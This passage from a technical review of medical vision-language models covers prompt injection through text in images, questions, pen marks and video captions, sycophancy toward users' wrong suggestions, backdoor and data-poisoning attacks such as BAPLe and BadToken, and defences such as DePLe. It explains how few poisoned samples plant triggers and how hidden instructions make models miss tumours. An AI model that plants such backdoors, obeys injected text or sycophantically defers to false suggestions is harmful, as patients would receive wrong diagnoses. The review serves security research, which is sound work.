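In Loughzali and colleagues' experiment, random changes of the same size as the attack did no harm. This is evidence against their warning that ordinary scanning, compression and transmission could cause the same failures without an attacker. Natural noise does cause errors, but it would be very unlikely to push tens of thousands of pixels in the directions needed to produce these failures.

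## Misleading text in the image or the question

A false finding written on the image or stated in the question can cause a wrong diagnosis without any computed pixel changes. Adding one takes no technical skill and can happen by accident.

### Why the model can't keep data and instructions apart

LLaVA-Med's language model receives the image and the question as one sequence. A square of the image showing the word "benign" and the typed word "benign" arrive in the same format, with nothing to mark which is part of the scan and which is part of the doctor's request. Training gives a model a tendency to treat some passages as requests, but the software does not enforce it.

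Text also competes with the image for influence. The language model combines the items in the sequence by attention, which gives each item j a score s and a weight a:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The weights of the image squares and the words together add up to 1, so when some words gain weight, everything else loses it. Suppose 256 squares and a 20-word question all have a score of 0. The image then gets 93% of the attention. If someone adds ten words claiming that the scan is normal, each with a score of 3, the image's share falls to 54%. A real model repeats this step many times with different scores.

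In *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in general-purpose models, including LLaVA. When a user pressed the model to change its answer, the average attention to the pressuring words was 0.076, compared with 0.045 without pressure. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, and the comparison is hard to interpret because a prompt without pressure has no such words to measure.

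### Hidden instructions in cancer images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether a prompt injection could make a model overlook a cancer. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed and clearly visible tumours: three each of liver CT, liver MRI, liver ultrasound, melanoma photographs, endoscopy and microscope slides. They asked four general-purpose models to describe the images, but added an instruction to report nothing wrong.

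The 594 attacks put this text in the typed request, in the image itself or in another image shown just before it. Text in an image was large and clear, low in contrast, or tiny.

| Model | Tumours missed, no injection | Tumours missed, with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

All four increases were statistically significant, although the study used the same 18 images throughout. The models were also unreliable without an attack, even on tumours chosen because they were obvious.

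Faint or tiny text misled GPT-4o and Reka Core about as often as large, clear text did. Faint text worked less well on the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of tumours when the text was faint, compared with 69% when it was easy to read. The model probably couldn't read the faint text, since it missed more tumours than that with no injection. Text in the preceding image did less harm overall.

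The attack worked on every type of image. On average, it raised the miss rate by 32 percentage points for ultrasound and endoscopy and by 61 points for microscope slides. An attacker doesn't need access to the model, only to the image or the request before the model receives it, for example through a malicious browser extension. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues consider the flaw fundamental because the model is built to follow the instructions in its input.

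### Pen marks and watermarks

Pathologists often write on glass slides, for instance to note how many lymph nodes contain cancer. *A pen mark is all you need* (Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues) reports pen marks on 18.1% of slides at five German institutions, and two-thirds of the marked slides had readable text. In nine collections from a large public archive, the share of marked slides ranged from 0.9% to 32.8%.

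They then tested how such notes affect Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, using 72 cases and 3,888 observations. They showed the models each slide without a label, with a correct label and with a false one. Without a label, the models averaged 52% accuracy on the stage of a bowel tumour, 31% on the number of affected lymph nodes and 64% on the mutation behind a thyroid cancer. All three scored 0% with a false handwritten label, while with a correct one both Claude models scored 100% and GPT-4o scored 84%.

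There is some reason to rely on a label, since a pathologist's note is usually right. A watermark is a weaker clue. In another test, the models had to identify which of five organs a tumour came from, on slides with the logo of an invented prostate or ovarian cancer centre.

| Model | No watermark | Wrong centre | Right centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 30% | 9% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 7% | 90% |
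| GPT-4o | 18% | 0% | 100% |

The last column also shows that marked slides can inflate benchmark scores. GPT-4o appears perfect on slides with the right logo, but otherwise does no better than guessing at the same task. Tests on marked slides may therefore measure how well a model reads text in the image rather than how well it performs the task.

The models seldom pointed out the conflict. When they were asked to flag anything suspicious, the thyroid task was the only one in which they flagged slides with false labels significantly more often than unlabelled slides.

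Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues call these cases incidental prompt injections, although a pen mark isn't an instruction and the models treated it more as the answer than as a command. A security filter that searches images for commands would therefore let a false diagnosis through.

### False captions in surgical video

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on 100 video clips. The eight tasks included detecting bleeding, noticing a needle left in the abdomen and rating the surgeon's skill. The false text was either a sentence in the question or a caption in the corner of the picture.

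| Model | No false text | In the question | Caption in first frame only | Caption in last frame only | Caption throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 73% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 57% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 70% | 21% | 39% | 59% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 39% | 24% |

A caption in only the first frame cut Qwen's accuracy by 31 points, although most clips had about 750 frames (30 seconds at 25 frames per second). This is possibly because models usually process only a sample of a video's frames, and a single frame has much more influence in a small sample.

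False captions can also make models report findings that aren't there. In ten clips without bleeding, a caption reporting bleeding lowered Qwen's accuracy from 70% to 3%. Captions made to look like a readout from the surgical equipment were usually less effective than obvious ones, but they misled o4-mini-high just as often. A surgeon glancing at the screen might not notice such a caption.

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues also had the models assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before deciding whether a clip showed bleeding. With a false caption present, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. Each figure comes from ten clips shown three times, so the drop for o4-mini-high is a difference of four answers and could be due to chance.

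The false caption also made these intermediate assessments worse. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues conclude that the caption disrupts the model's perception, not just its final decision. That may be right, but the models wrote the assessments after processing the caption, so it could have changed the assessments without changing the image encoder's output.

### What this means for LLaVA-Med, BiomedCLIP and PMC-CLIP

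None of these three studies tested LLaVA-Med or the two contrastive models. LLaVA-Med's design offers no protection against written text, since its image features and words share one sequence. Tiny writing probably wouldn't affect it, because the model shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which would leave letters that take up 2% of the image's height only four or five pixels tall. Larger writing might, because LLaVA-Med uses CLIP's image encoder, and CLIP can read well enough to classify an apple as an iPod if someone sticks a note with that word on the apple.

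Words in an image can change a contrastive model's match score, even though the model can't follow instructions. Contrastive training rewards anything that helps the model pair an image with its caption. If a chart and its caption both contain the word "survival", recognising the written word is an easy way to match them. BiomedCLIP had more opportunity to learn this than PMC-CLIP because it trained on more charts.

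The effect on a diagnosis could be large even if the embedding moves only slightly. In the pneumonia example at the start, similarities of 0.30 to "pneumonia" and 0.27 to "normal lung" gave pneumonia a score of 95%. If the word "normal" written on the film changed these similarities to 0.28 and 0.29, the score for pneumonia would fall to 27%. These numbers are invented, and only a test on the two models could show how far real writing moves their embeddings.

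### Users who suggest the wrong answer

A model is sycophantic if it tends to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Researchers have directly measured this tendency in LLaVA-Med.

*EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds a wrong suggestion to each of 2,122 multiple-choice questions about medical images, attributing it, for example, to a website, a professor or the doctor's long experience. Its sycophancy rate is the share of replies that match the suggestion. Xu and colleagues instead started with questions that a model had answered correctly, pressured it to reconsider, and counted how often the answer changed.

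| Model | Accuracy without a suggestion, EchoBench | Replies matching the wrong suggestion, EchoBench | Correct answers changed under pressure, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 32.8% | 98.8% | 64.4% |
| LLaVA (7B) | 43.5% | 55.4% | 67.6% |
| MedDr (medical) | 52.5% | 58.5% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4o | 63.1% | 57.8% | 36.4% |

LLaVA-Med's 98.8% sycophancy rate partly reflects how poorly it answered the questions before the user suggested anything. Its answer changed in only 71% of cases, because in most of the others it had already picked the wrong option that the user then suggested. Yuan and colleagues attribute its poor results mainly to its failure to follow the task's instructions. A model that repeats whatever the question contains would get a very high sycophancy rate without weighing the user's opinion. This would fit the earlier audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, in which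 LLaVA-Med answered yes to everything.

Xu and colleagues conclude that medical training makes models more sycophantic, since their four medical models changed 70.5% of their correct answers on average, compared with 53.3% for the general-purpose open models. Comparisons between the most similar medical and general-purpose models don't support this. LLaVA-Med changed slightly fewer answers than LLaVA, and MedGemma changed only slightly more than Gemma 3 of the same size (67.8% against 63.0%).

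Their measure also can't distinguish sycophancy from guessing. The questions had four options, so a model that chose a new answer at random would abandon a correct one 75% of the time. MedDr's rate was between 74.3% and 76.1% for all seven kinds of pressure, so it may have been answering at random.

Both benchmarks probably overstate how often ordinary users mislead a model. Yuan and colleagues kept only suggestions that had worked in preliminary trials, and Xu and colleagues kept only questions on which pressure had already changed a model's answer. Still, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the lowest rate of the commercial models in EchoBench, gave the suggested wrong answer 46% of the time. Models also tended to repeat the suggested wrong answer more often in the specialties where they were less accurate.

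Models also need to accept correction, because doctors are often right. When a model made a mistake, Yuan and colleagues told it the correct answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash corrected 96% of its errors, but GPT-4.1 corrected only 17%, although it had accepted 59% of the wrong suggestions. Timing may explain GPT-4.1's behavior, since the wrong suggestions came with the question and the corrections came after the model had answered.

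### Aloe-Vision's robustness tests

Guasch-Martí and colleagues tested their Aloe-Vision models and others, including GPT-5.2, on HEART, a benchmark built from eight medical datasets that include X-rays, MRI and ultrasound. HEART has 2,979 unaltered examples and more than 21,000 misleading ones. Some of the misleading examples have a false caption, either written in the image or included in the question. Others have a legend that doesn't fit the image or, in the sycophancy test, a question that suggests a label or a location.

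The table shows accuracy on classification questions, where guessing would score 41.7%.

| Model | Unaltered | False caption in image | False caption in question | Suggested answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.2% | 6.4% | 10.9% | 38.5% |
| Lingshu-7B | 78.8% | 1.2% | 18.8% | 45.4% |
| Hulu-Med-32B | 68.4% | 1.3% | 4.1% | 35.4% |
| Aloe-Vision-7B | 59.6% | 2.3% | 15.0% | 41.6% |
| Aloe-Vision-7B, robustness-trained | 65.3% | 13.7% | 43.8% | 50.2% |
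| Aloe-Vision-72B | 63.0% | 3.5% | 8.2% | 75.0% |
| Aloe-Vision-72B, robustness-trained | 66.6% | 16.2% | 51.0% | 63.5% |

A model that was guessing would still get some answers right, so the models that scored near zero must have been giving the answer in the caption. Lingshu-7B had the highest accuracy on unaltered images and one of the largest drops.

To make the models more robust, Guasch-Martí and colleagues applied the same kinds of misleading text to FracAtlas, a set of X-rays for detecting fractures, and trained the models on 17,200 examples in a single pass. The gains carried over to the other specialties and types of image in HEART, which doesn't include FracAtlas, so the models seem to have learned something general about conflicts between text and image. Their accuracy on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed.

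This test was still favourable to the models, because it used the same kinds of manipulation as the training examples. It doesn't show how they would handle new kinds. The larger model's accuracy rose from 8.2% to 51.0% when the false caption was in the question, but reached only 16.2% when it was in the image, still well below chance.

In one case the training lowered accuracy. The larger model's score with a suggested answer fell from 75.0% to 63.5%. The original 75.0% is odd because it is higher than the model's accuracy without a suggestion. One possible explanation is that the model tended to reject the suggestion, which left it fewer options to choose from.

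On detection questions, which concern a particular region of the image, robustness training helped both models with every kind of misleading input. With a misleading suggested location, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 68.6% for the smaller model and from 19.7% to 54.3% for the larger one. With a false caption in the image, the larger model's accuracy rose from 4.0% to 31.0%, while the smaller one had already scored 66.4% before the training. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 70.9% to less than 15% with every kind of misleading input.

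### Questions that don't fit the image

A question can mislead even if it contains no false claim about the diagnosis. Someone may attach the wrong scan, or ask about a CT when the image is an MRI. *Medical MLLM Is Vulnerable* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes such mismatches as ordinary clinical errors, which can come from staff mistakes or differences in how institutions store and label images.

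The safe response is to point out the mismatch, but a generative model may answer as if the question were correct. In the oncology study, all the models sometimes described a spleen, kidneys or a pancreas that wasn't visible, because the request asked about those organs. A doctor who attaches the wrong scan could therefore get a plausible report on an organ the scan doesn't show.

Huang and colleagues also found that LLaVA-Med and related models could be led to answer harmful requests that they should refuse.

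### Defences and how well they work

The easiest defence is to warn the model in the prompt, but its effect varies greatly between models. Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues told three models to judge only the tissue and disregard labels and watermarks. Accuracy with false text stayed below 7% for all three. With correct text, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 91% to 100%, so the warning apparently made it rely more on the label.

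In the oncology study, instructions to behave ethically reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28% of scenarios, a substantial improvement given that the model missed 17% of tumours without any attack. The same instructions didn't significantly help the other three models. Using a second copy of the model to check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation didn't significantly help either, because the second copy had the same weaknesses.

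Warnings work better against wrong suggestions from users. Yuan and colleagues prompted the models to check every claim against the image, or gave them examples of blind agreement and independent judgement. The examples lowered GPT-4.1's sycophancy rate from 59% to 34% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 46% to 28%, without reducing their normal accuracy. LLaVA-Med's rate fell only from 98.8% to 96.1%. A warning is an instruction, so it can do little for a model that follows instructions badly.

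Xu and colleagues tried another approach, in which the model first summarizes the objective findings, leaving out any pressure from the user, and then answers from the summary. This way, LLaVA-Med kept its correct answer in 41.5% of the cases where pressure had previously changed it. Telling it to act as a confident expert did better, at 53.7%. The paper's best result, 94.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, is doubtful because a more detailed table in the same paper gives that model an average of 18.8%.

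The separation is also incomplete, because the user's words are still in the model's context while it writes the summary. A stricter design would analyse the image in a separate run with a neutral question, before the model receives the user's opinion. This should prevent the user's suggestion from influencing the findings, but it wouldn't protect against misleading text in the image.

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues propose, but did not test, software that checks each video frame for writing before the model receives it. Text recognition can find clear printed letters, as the BiomedCLIP team showed with panel labels, but faint or tiny writing, which was enough to mislead GPT-4o, is harder to detect. Deleting all writing would also remove legitimate text that many medical images contain, such as a measurement or a marker for the left side. Erasing a pen mark drawn across a tumour could damage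 the image of the tumour itself.

They also suggest comparing a model's intermediate findings with its conclusion, and raising an alarm if, for example, it reports flowing blood but no bleeding. This check misses the error if the false caption changes both in the same direction, because the wrong answer is then consistent. Their own results show this weakness, since o4-mini-high under attack assessed the flow of blood correctly in 37% of cases and reached the correct conclusion in 37%.

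## Hidden triggers planted during training or adaptation

The attacks described so far change only the model's input. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first alters the model itself so that it later gives a chosen wrong answer to any image containing the trigger.

The attacker has two goals. The model must classify ordinary images correctly, or its users will notice, and it must put every triggered image in the attacker's class. As a training objective, this is

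$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{clean}} L(f_\theta(x),\,y) \;+\; \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{poisoned}} L(f_\theta(B(x)),\,t)$$

where f is the model, θ the parameters that the attack can influence, L the error, B(x) the image x with the trigger added, and t the attacker's class. The first sum is ordinary training and the second plants the backdoor. They rarely conflict, because clean images don't contain the trigger. Clean accuracy measures success on the first part and backdoor accuracy on the second. A hospital that tests a model on its own scans measures only the first.

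A backdoor can enter through public training data, through model files that someone has altered, or through a shared prompt.

### How few poisoned pairs are enough

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) added a small patch to 300 of 3 million captioned web images (0.01%) and paired those 300 with captions about one chosen subject. They then trained CLIP-type models on the full set. In zero-shot tests with 1,000 classes, the models assigned about half of all images with the patch to the chosen class. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on normal images.

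Just 300 pairs are enough because the patch is the only thing their images have in common. The easiest way for the model to match these images with their captions is to move the embedding of any image with the patch towards the chosen subject.

The number of poisoned pairs seems to matter more than their share of the data. In Carlini and Terzis's tests, 300 pairs worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million. Dataset size mattered more with 75 pairs, which worked in datasets of up to about a million but less well in larger ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a similar pattern in text models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Training on 250 poisoned documents made every model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not enough, even though the largest models had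 trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Further training on clean data weakened a backdoor only slowly.

The type of image encoder may matter too. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, tested a patch attack on a ResNet-50, the type of encoder in PMC-CLIP. With 0.01% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 100% of the time. For a ViT-B/16, the type in BiomedCLIP, they poisoned 0.1% of the data and the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time. Both encoders had learned from web images, so the difference may not carry over to medical figures.

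Changing the result for a single known image takes even less poisoned data and doesn't require a trigger. Three poisoned pairs among 3 million misdirected a chosen image 40% of the time, and 15 among 15 million did so 20% of the time. But the attacker must have the exact image before training starts. This rules out targeting most patients, whose scans don't exist yet, but someone could still target an image they plan to submit later, for example with an insurance claim.

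### Could fabricated papers poison a medical model?

These experiments used web data, so what follows for PubMed Central is inference.

PMC-15M, the training data for BiomedCLIP, has about 15 million image-text pairs, roughly five from each article. If 300 poisoned pairs were enough regardless of dataset size, 60 articles could supply them. If the poisoned share of the data matters instead, and poisoning BiomedCLIP's encoder takes 0.1%, an attacker would need about 15,000 pairs from 3,000 articles. The true number is probably between these. PMC-OA, used for PMC-CLIP, would be an easier target because it is smaller and its software cuts each compound figure into panels, so one figure can supply several pairs. Between 165 (0.01%) and 300 poisoned pairs might be enough, and 40 to 70 figures could supply them.

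Publishing dozens of papers with the same hidden mark would be slow and would leave a public record of the authors' names. Web datasets are easier to poison. Many are only lists of links, and Huang, Erfani and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker could control 0.01% of such a dataset by buying expired web addresses for $10. PubMed Central stores the papers itself, so this method wouldn't work there. Processing the figures could also damage the trigger. PMC-OA's software might crop it or pair the panel with the wrong caption, and a mark in one panel of a large figure would become tiny when BiomedCLIP shrinks the whole figure.

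The automatic filters offer less protection than they seem to. They are designed to remove irrelevant images, so they are likely to keep a fake X-ray if the image and caption are convincing.

Triggers planted in new papers are a risk for models trained on newer collections, but not for the original PMC-CLIP, BiomedCLIP or LLaVA-Med, whose data came from papers available in 2022.

False papers can also do harm without a trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) tested this with text. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training data raised harmful responses by 4.8% in that study but didn't change scores on standard benchmarks. The study's supplement shows that PubMed Central and PubMed abstracts supply most of the medical concepts in The Pile, a large collection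 of training text. The literature is therefore an important source for text models, but this doesn't show that anyone could get enough false papers into it. For images, rare diseases are probably the most vulnerable, because a few invented figures could outnumber the real ones for a condition with only a handful of published cases.

Backdoors can even arise by accident. In a public dataset of web images, Huang, Erfani and colleagues found 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. They then searched for a trigger pattern and found one that worked on 92% of test images in their own model and another that worked on 99% in a publicly released OpenCLIP model. This isn't conclusive, because such a search might also find an effective pattern in a model without a backdoor. Repeated elements in journal figures, such as logos, could have the same effect.

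Huang, Erfani and colleagues also propose detecting poisoned images by looking for outliers, since their embeddings tend to be far from those of other images. Removing the most isolated 10% of the data and retraining cut the attack's success rate to below 1% for most triggers, with little loss of normal accuracy. In medical data, this could also remove images of rare diseases, which may be outliers too.

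### Altered model files and the MedCLIP pilot study

Altering a finished model is much easier than poisoning an archive. In *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (January 2024) consider the release of model files the weakest point in the supply chain. An attacker can download a model, plant a backdoor and upload the result to a public repository under a plausible name. Their pilot study tested MedCLIP, the chest X-ray model designed to avoid false negatives in contrastive training.

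MedCLIP's remedy for false negatives makes mislabelled data more harmful, because it matches a triggered X-ray that has one false label with every sentence that fits that label. Jin and colleagues combined this mislabelling with a second step that pushes the embeddings of triggered images away from where the original model would put them, while keeping those of clean images in place.

On COVID-19 X-rays, a small patch then sent over 99% of triggered images to the attacker's class, while accuracy on clean images was about 79%. The results tables don't include the unaltered model, so they don't show how much the attack reduced that accuracy. On RSNA pneumonia X-rays, the patch succeeded only 47% to 63% of the time, depending on the image encoder. The two classes in that test were the same size, so a model without a backdoor might send about half the images to the attacker's class anyway. A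 faint pattern spread over the whole image worked at least 99% of the time on both datasets.

The paper is inconsistent about how much poisoned data this took. The abstract gives 0.05%, the results section 0.5% for the faint pattern, and the conclusion 5%. The appendix lists proportions from 0.05 to 0.2, and the published algorithm treats them as probabilities, so the real share was probably 5% to 20% of the images used for fine-tuning. The pilot is good evidence that someone who controls the fine-tuning can plant a backdoor, but not that a tiny amount of poisoned data is enough.

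Jin and colleagues also tried three existing defences against the patch, and none worked well:

- Distorting the images before classification lowered the attack's success only from 99.8% to 98.1%.
- A detector that looks for altered models was right 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
- Masking suspicious parts of the image reduced clean accuracy to 37%.

An altered encoder can also compromise a generative model built on it. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) tested this with LLaVA, LLaVA-Med's general-purpose predecessor. With a backdoored encoder, LLaVA answered 77.6% of questions about normal photographs correctly, compared with 78.5% with a clean encoder. When the photographs contained the trigger, the backdoored version answered only 0.5% correctly. The attack took two hours, and a detector designed for such encoders did not detect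 it. LLaVA-Med also relies on a downloaded image encoder, which stayed frozen throughout its training, so training couldn't have removed a backdoor from it.

The language model is also downloaded. *Under the Skin* (2026), a study of vision-language models, describes planting backdoors with text triggers by fine-tuning on poisoned text alone. Checking only the image encoder would miss a backdoor in the language model.

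### BAPLe and backdoored prompts

*BAPLe* (Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can use prompt learning to plant a backdoor without altering the model. The attack hides the backdoor in the prompt, the few trained input vectors placed before the class names. A hospital might get a prompt for its task by sending a small set of labelled images to an outside company, or by downloading one that somebody has shared. Checking the model files against the originals won't reveal a backdoor in the prompt, because the files are unchanged.

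An invented example shows how a prompt can hold a backdoor. Each embedding has three numbers, and the third is zero for every ordinary X-ray. An X-ray with pneumonia has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). The backdoored prompt gives the description "pneumonia" the embedding (1, 0, −1) and "normal" (0, 1, 1). Each description's score is found by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers for the image and adding the results. This ranks the two descriptions as cosine similarity would because their embeddings have the same length. Pneumonia scores 0.8 and normal 0.6, so the model is right. A trigger that raises the image's third number to 0.2 changes the scores to 0.6 for pneumonia and 0.8 for normal, so the model is wrong. Tests on clean X-rays cannot reveal the backdoor because their third number is always zero.

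BAPLe trains the trigger along with the prompt. The trigger combines a small visible patch, which can look like an ordinary logo or symbol, with noise too faint to see. In tests on PLIP, a contrastive model for pathology, the patch alone gave a backdoor accuracy of 82.8%, the noise alone 93.7% and both together 99.9%.

The attack requires few poisoned images. In a set of 288 pathology images, poisoning eight gave a backdoor accuracy above 90%. Hanif and colleagues call this a poisoning rate of 5%, although eight of 288 is 2.8%. On PLIP, backdoor accuracy was 58.6% at a stated rate of 1% and 95.2% at 3%. The attack also needs a reasonable amount of training data. With two images per class, backdoor accuracy was only 0.8%.

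### BAPLe++ and BiomedCLIP

Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, returned to this attack in November 2026 with the same four models and six datasets. They tested MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP on three sets of chest X-rays, and PLIP and QuiltNet, another pathology model, on three sets of tissue images. Neither paper tested PMC-CLIP. The results for BiomedCLIP, averaged over every class the attacker might choose, were:

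| Chest X-rays | Clean accuracy, clean prompt | Clean accuracy, backdoored prompt | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID | 84.3% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| RSNA18 | 58.2% | 63.6% | 99.9% |
| MIMIC | 35.1% | 36.8% | 99.6% |

A hospital that compared the two prompts on clean X-rays like those in RSNA18 would choose the backdoored one, because it is 5.4 percentage points more accurate. The model would then misclassify almost every X-ray that contains the trigger. A larger validation set wouldn't reveal the problem, since the added images wouldn't contain the trigger either.

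The backdoor probably didn't cause the higher accuracy. The clean-prompt figures come from the 2024 paper, while Khan and colleagues retrained the backdoored prompts. The same attack had a clean accuracy of 62.0% in the 2024 paper, so repeating the experiment changed the result by 1.6 points. With only 32 training images per class, the choice of images could account for much of the remaining difference.

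The attack is sometimes easier to detect. For MedCLIP on the MIMIC X-rays, clean accuracy fell from 58.5% with a clean prompt to 47.2% with a backdoored one. A hospital could notice this drop only if it had a clean prompt for comparison.

BiomedCLIP also seems unusually easy to attack this way. BadNets, an older method that uses a fixed patch not adjusted to the model, had a backdoor accuracy of 94.2% on RSNA18 with BiomedCLIP but only 37.3% with MedCLIP. The patch changes an image's embedding in the same way whichever class the attacker wants, so training must have adjusted the prompt to match the changed embedding to that class.

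### Moving a backdoor to another model

Khan and colleagues then took prompts and triggers made for one model and used them unchanged on another. On BiomedCLIP, backdoors made on MedCLIP had a backdoor accuracy less than ten percentage points below that of attacks made for BiomedCLIP itself. Backdoors made on BiomedCLIP weakened considerably when used on MedCLIP. The MedCLIP backdoors may transfer well because BiomedCLIP's image encoder reacts strongly to foreign marks, as the BadNets result suggests, so a trigger designed for another model still moves its embeddings far enough for the attack to work.

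Transfer between the two pathology models was about equal in both directions but depended on the dataset. On the DigestPath dataset, backdoor accuracy hardly fell, but clean accuracy dropped substantially, so a user would probably reject the prompt after a routine test. The high backdoor accuracy might also be misleading, because a prompt that favours the attacker's class on all images would score well on triggered ones too.

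A hospital therefore can't assume that a shared prompt is harmless just because someone made it for a different model. One successful transfer also doesn't show that the next will work.

### Repairing a prompt with DePLe

Khan and colleagues also propose a defence called DePLe. It trains a new prompt p on a small set of clean labelled images and pushes it away from the suspect prompt p′:

$$\min_{p}\; L_{\text{clean}}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\left\lVert T_i(p') - T_i(p)\right\rVert^2$$

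T_i is the embedding of the description of class i, and C is the number of classes. The first part keeps the new prompt accurate, while the second rewards distance from the old descriptions. The attacker had placed the embeddings of those descriptions where triggered images would match them. Because all embeddings have length 1, each squared distance is at most 4, which limits the second part's influence.

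The alternative is to filter the image before the model processes it, which requires no training. The table compares the two approaches on COVID X-rays.

| Defence | MedCLIP, clean accuracy | MedCLIP, backdoor accuracy | BiomedCLIP, clean accuracy | BiomedCLIP, backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 99.6% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Blurring | 82.0% | 59.9% | 81.9% | 91.4% |
| JPEG compression | 79.6% | 55.1% | 73.8% | 88.4% |
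| Feature squeezing | 78.9% | 52.2% | 84.9% | 97.3% |
| Pixel deflection | 66.2% | 63.8% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| DePLe | 83.3% | 5.1% | 83.4% | 54.4% |

DePLe nearly removes the backdoor from MedCLIP, but on BiomedCLIP more than half of the triggered X-rays are still classified as the attacker's class. DePLe is still clearly better than the filters on BiomedCLIP. Only pixel deflection, which moves pixels around, comes close, and it lowers clean accuracy by 35 points. Filtering does better in a few other cases. On DigestPath with QuiltNet, for example, JPEG compression gives lower backdoor accuracy and higher clean accuracy than DePLe.

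Ordinary errors will always put some triggered images in the attacker's class. On the COVID X-rays, BiomedCLIP misclassifies 17% of images after the repair, so ordinary errors can't explain a backdoor accuracy of 54.4%. On RSNA18, DePLe reduced backdoor accuracy to 30.8%, but BiomedCLIP misclassifies 42% of clean images, so much of the remaining 30.8% could be ordinary error.

The remaining effect on the COVID X-rays may come from the trigger itself. Its noise was computed on BiomedCLIP's frozen encoder, so it may partly work like the adversarial perturbations described earlier, which need no backdoor. Replacing the prompt can't prevent that. Training a new prompt independently of the suspect one and measuring how often the trigger still works would test this explanation. The defence tables don't include this comparison, although training a new prompt is also the simplest remedy for a hospital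 that already has clean labelled images.

Khan and colleagues leave it to future work to test the defence against attackers who adapt to it. This is a serious gap, because defences against adversarial perturbations have often seemed effective until they were tested against attacks designed to defeat them. An attacker who expects hospitals to replace the prompt could look for a trigger that works with many prompts.

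### Backdoors in models that write answers

Backdoors in generative models can add text to an otherwise normal answer. *BadToken* (2025) describes such an attack on a model adapted to chest X-rays. When the trigger was present, the model added a harmful treatment suggestion to its usual description 98% of the time. It also did so for one of the 50 test images without the trigger. If that rate held in use, a hospital with hundreds of X-rays a day would probably see the suggestion within a day, but a backdoor with fewer false activations would be harder to notice. A correct description followed by a bad recommendation may be more convincing than a report that is wrong throughout.

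Nobody seems to have published a test of a training-time backdoor in LLaVA-Med itself. Poisoned papers could in principle reach its training conversations, because GPT-4 wrote these from captions and would have repeated a false diagnosis. But the conversations cover only 60,000 images from PMC-15M. If those images had been chosen at random, they would have included about six of 1,500 poisoned pairs in PMC-15M, far fewer than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed. The greater danger is probably a later fine-tuning set, which is often small. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* points out that 250 poisoned samples make up 2.5% of a set of 10,000 images.

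A related attack poisons the reference material a system looks up before it answers. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that LLaVA-Med answered 72.5% of true/false questions about one set of chest X-rays correctly with clean references and 46.6% with poisoned ones. The first figure is an average over several retrieval systems and the second comes from one, so the real effect could be somewhat larger or smaller. On MIMIC X-rays, accuracy was 66.0% without references, 65.9% with clean ones and 51.3% with poisoned ones. This attack doesn't change the model, so deleting the false references would undo the damage, whereas a backdoor in the model's parameters would remain.

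## Training data exposure and copied models

Even when a medical vision-language model works as intended, someone may use it to find out whose scans it was trained on, or collect its answers to build a copy.

### Public figures and private scans

The original PMC-CLIP, BiomedCLIP and LLaVA-Med have little confidential training data to expose. Their medical images come from open papers, so anyone can see the figures and captions without using the models. Zhang and colleagues describe such papers as "devoid of privacy issues", which is too strong. *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature* reports that a neural network can match chest X-rays of the same person. Someone who already has a named patient's X-ray could search for that patient among published images and read whatever the accompanying text reveals. This attack uses the publications, so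 deleting the models wouldn't prevent it.

A hospital that fine-tunes one of these models on its own scans adds private data to the training set. If the scans come from its HIV clinic, anyone who learns that a patient's scan was included also learns the patient's diagnosis, even without recovering the scan.

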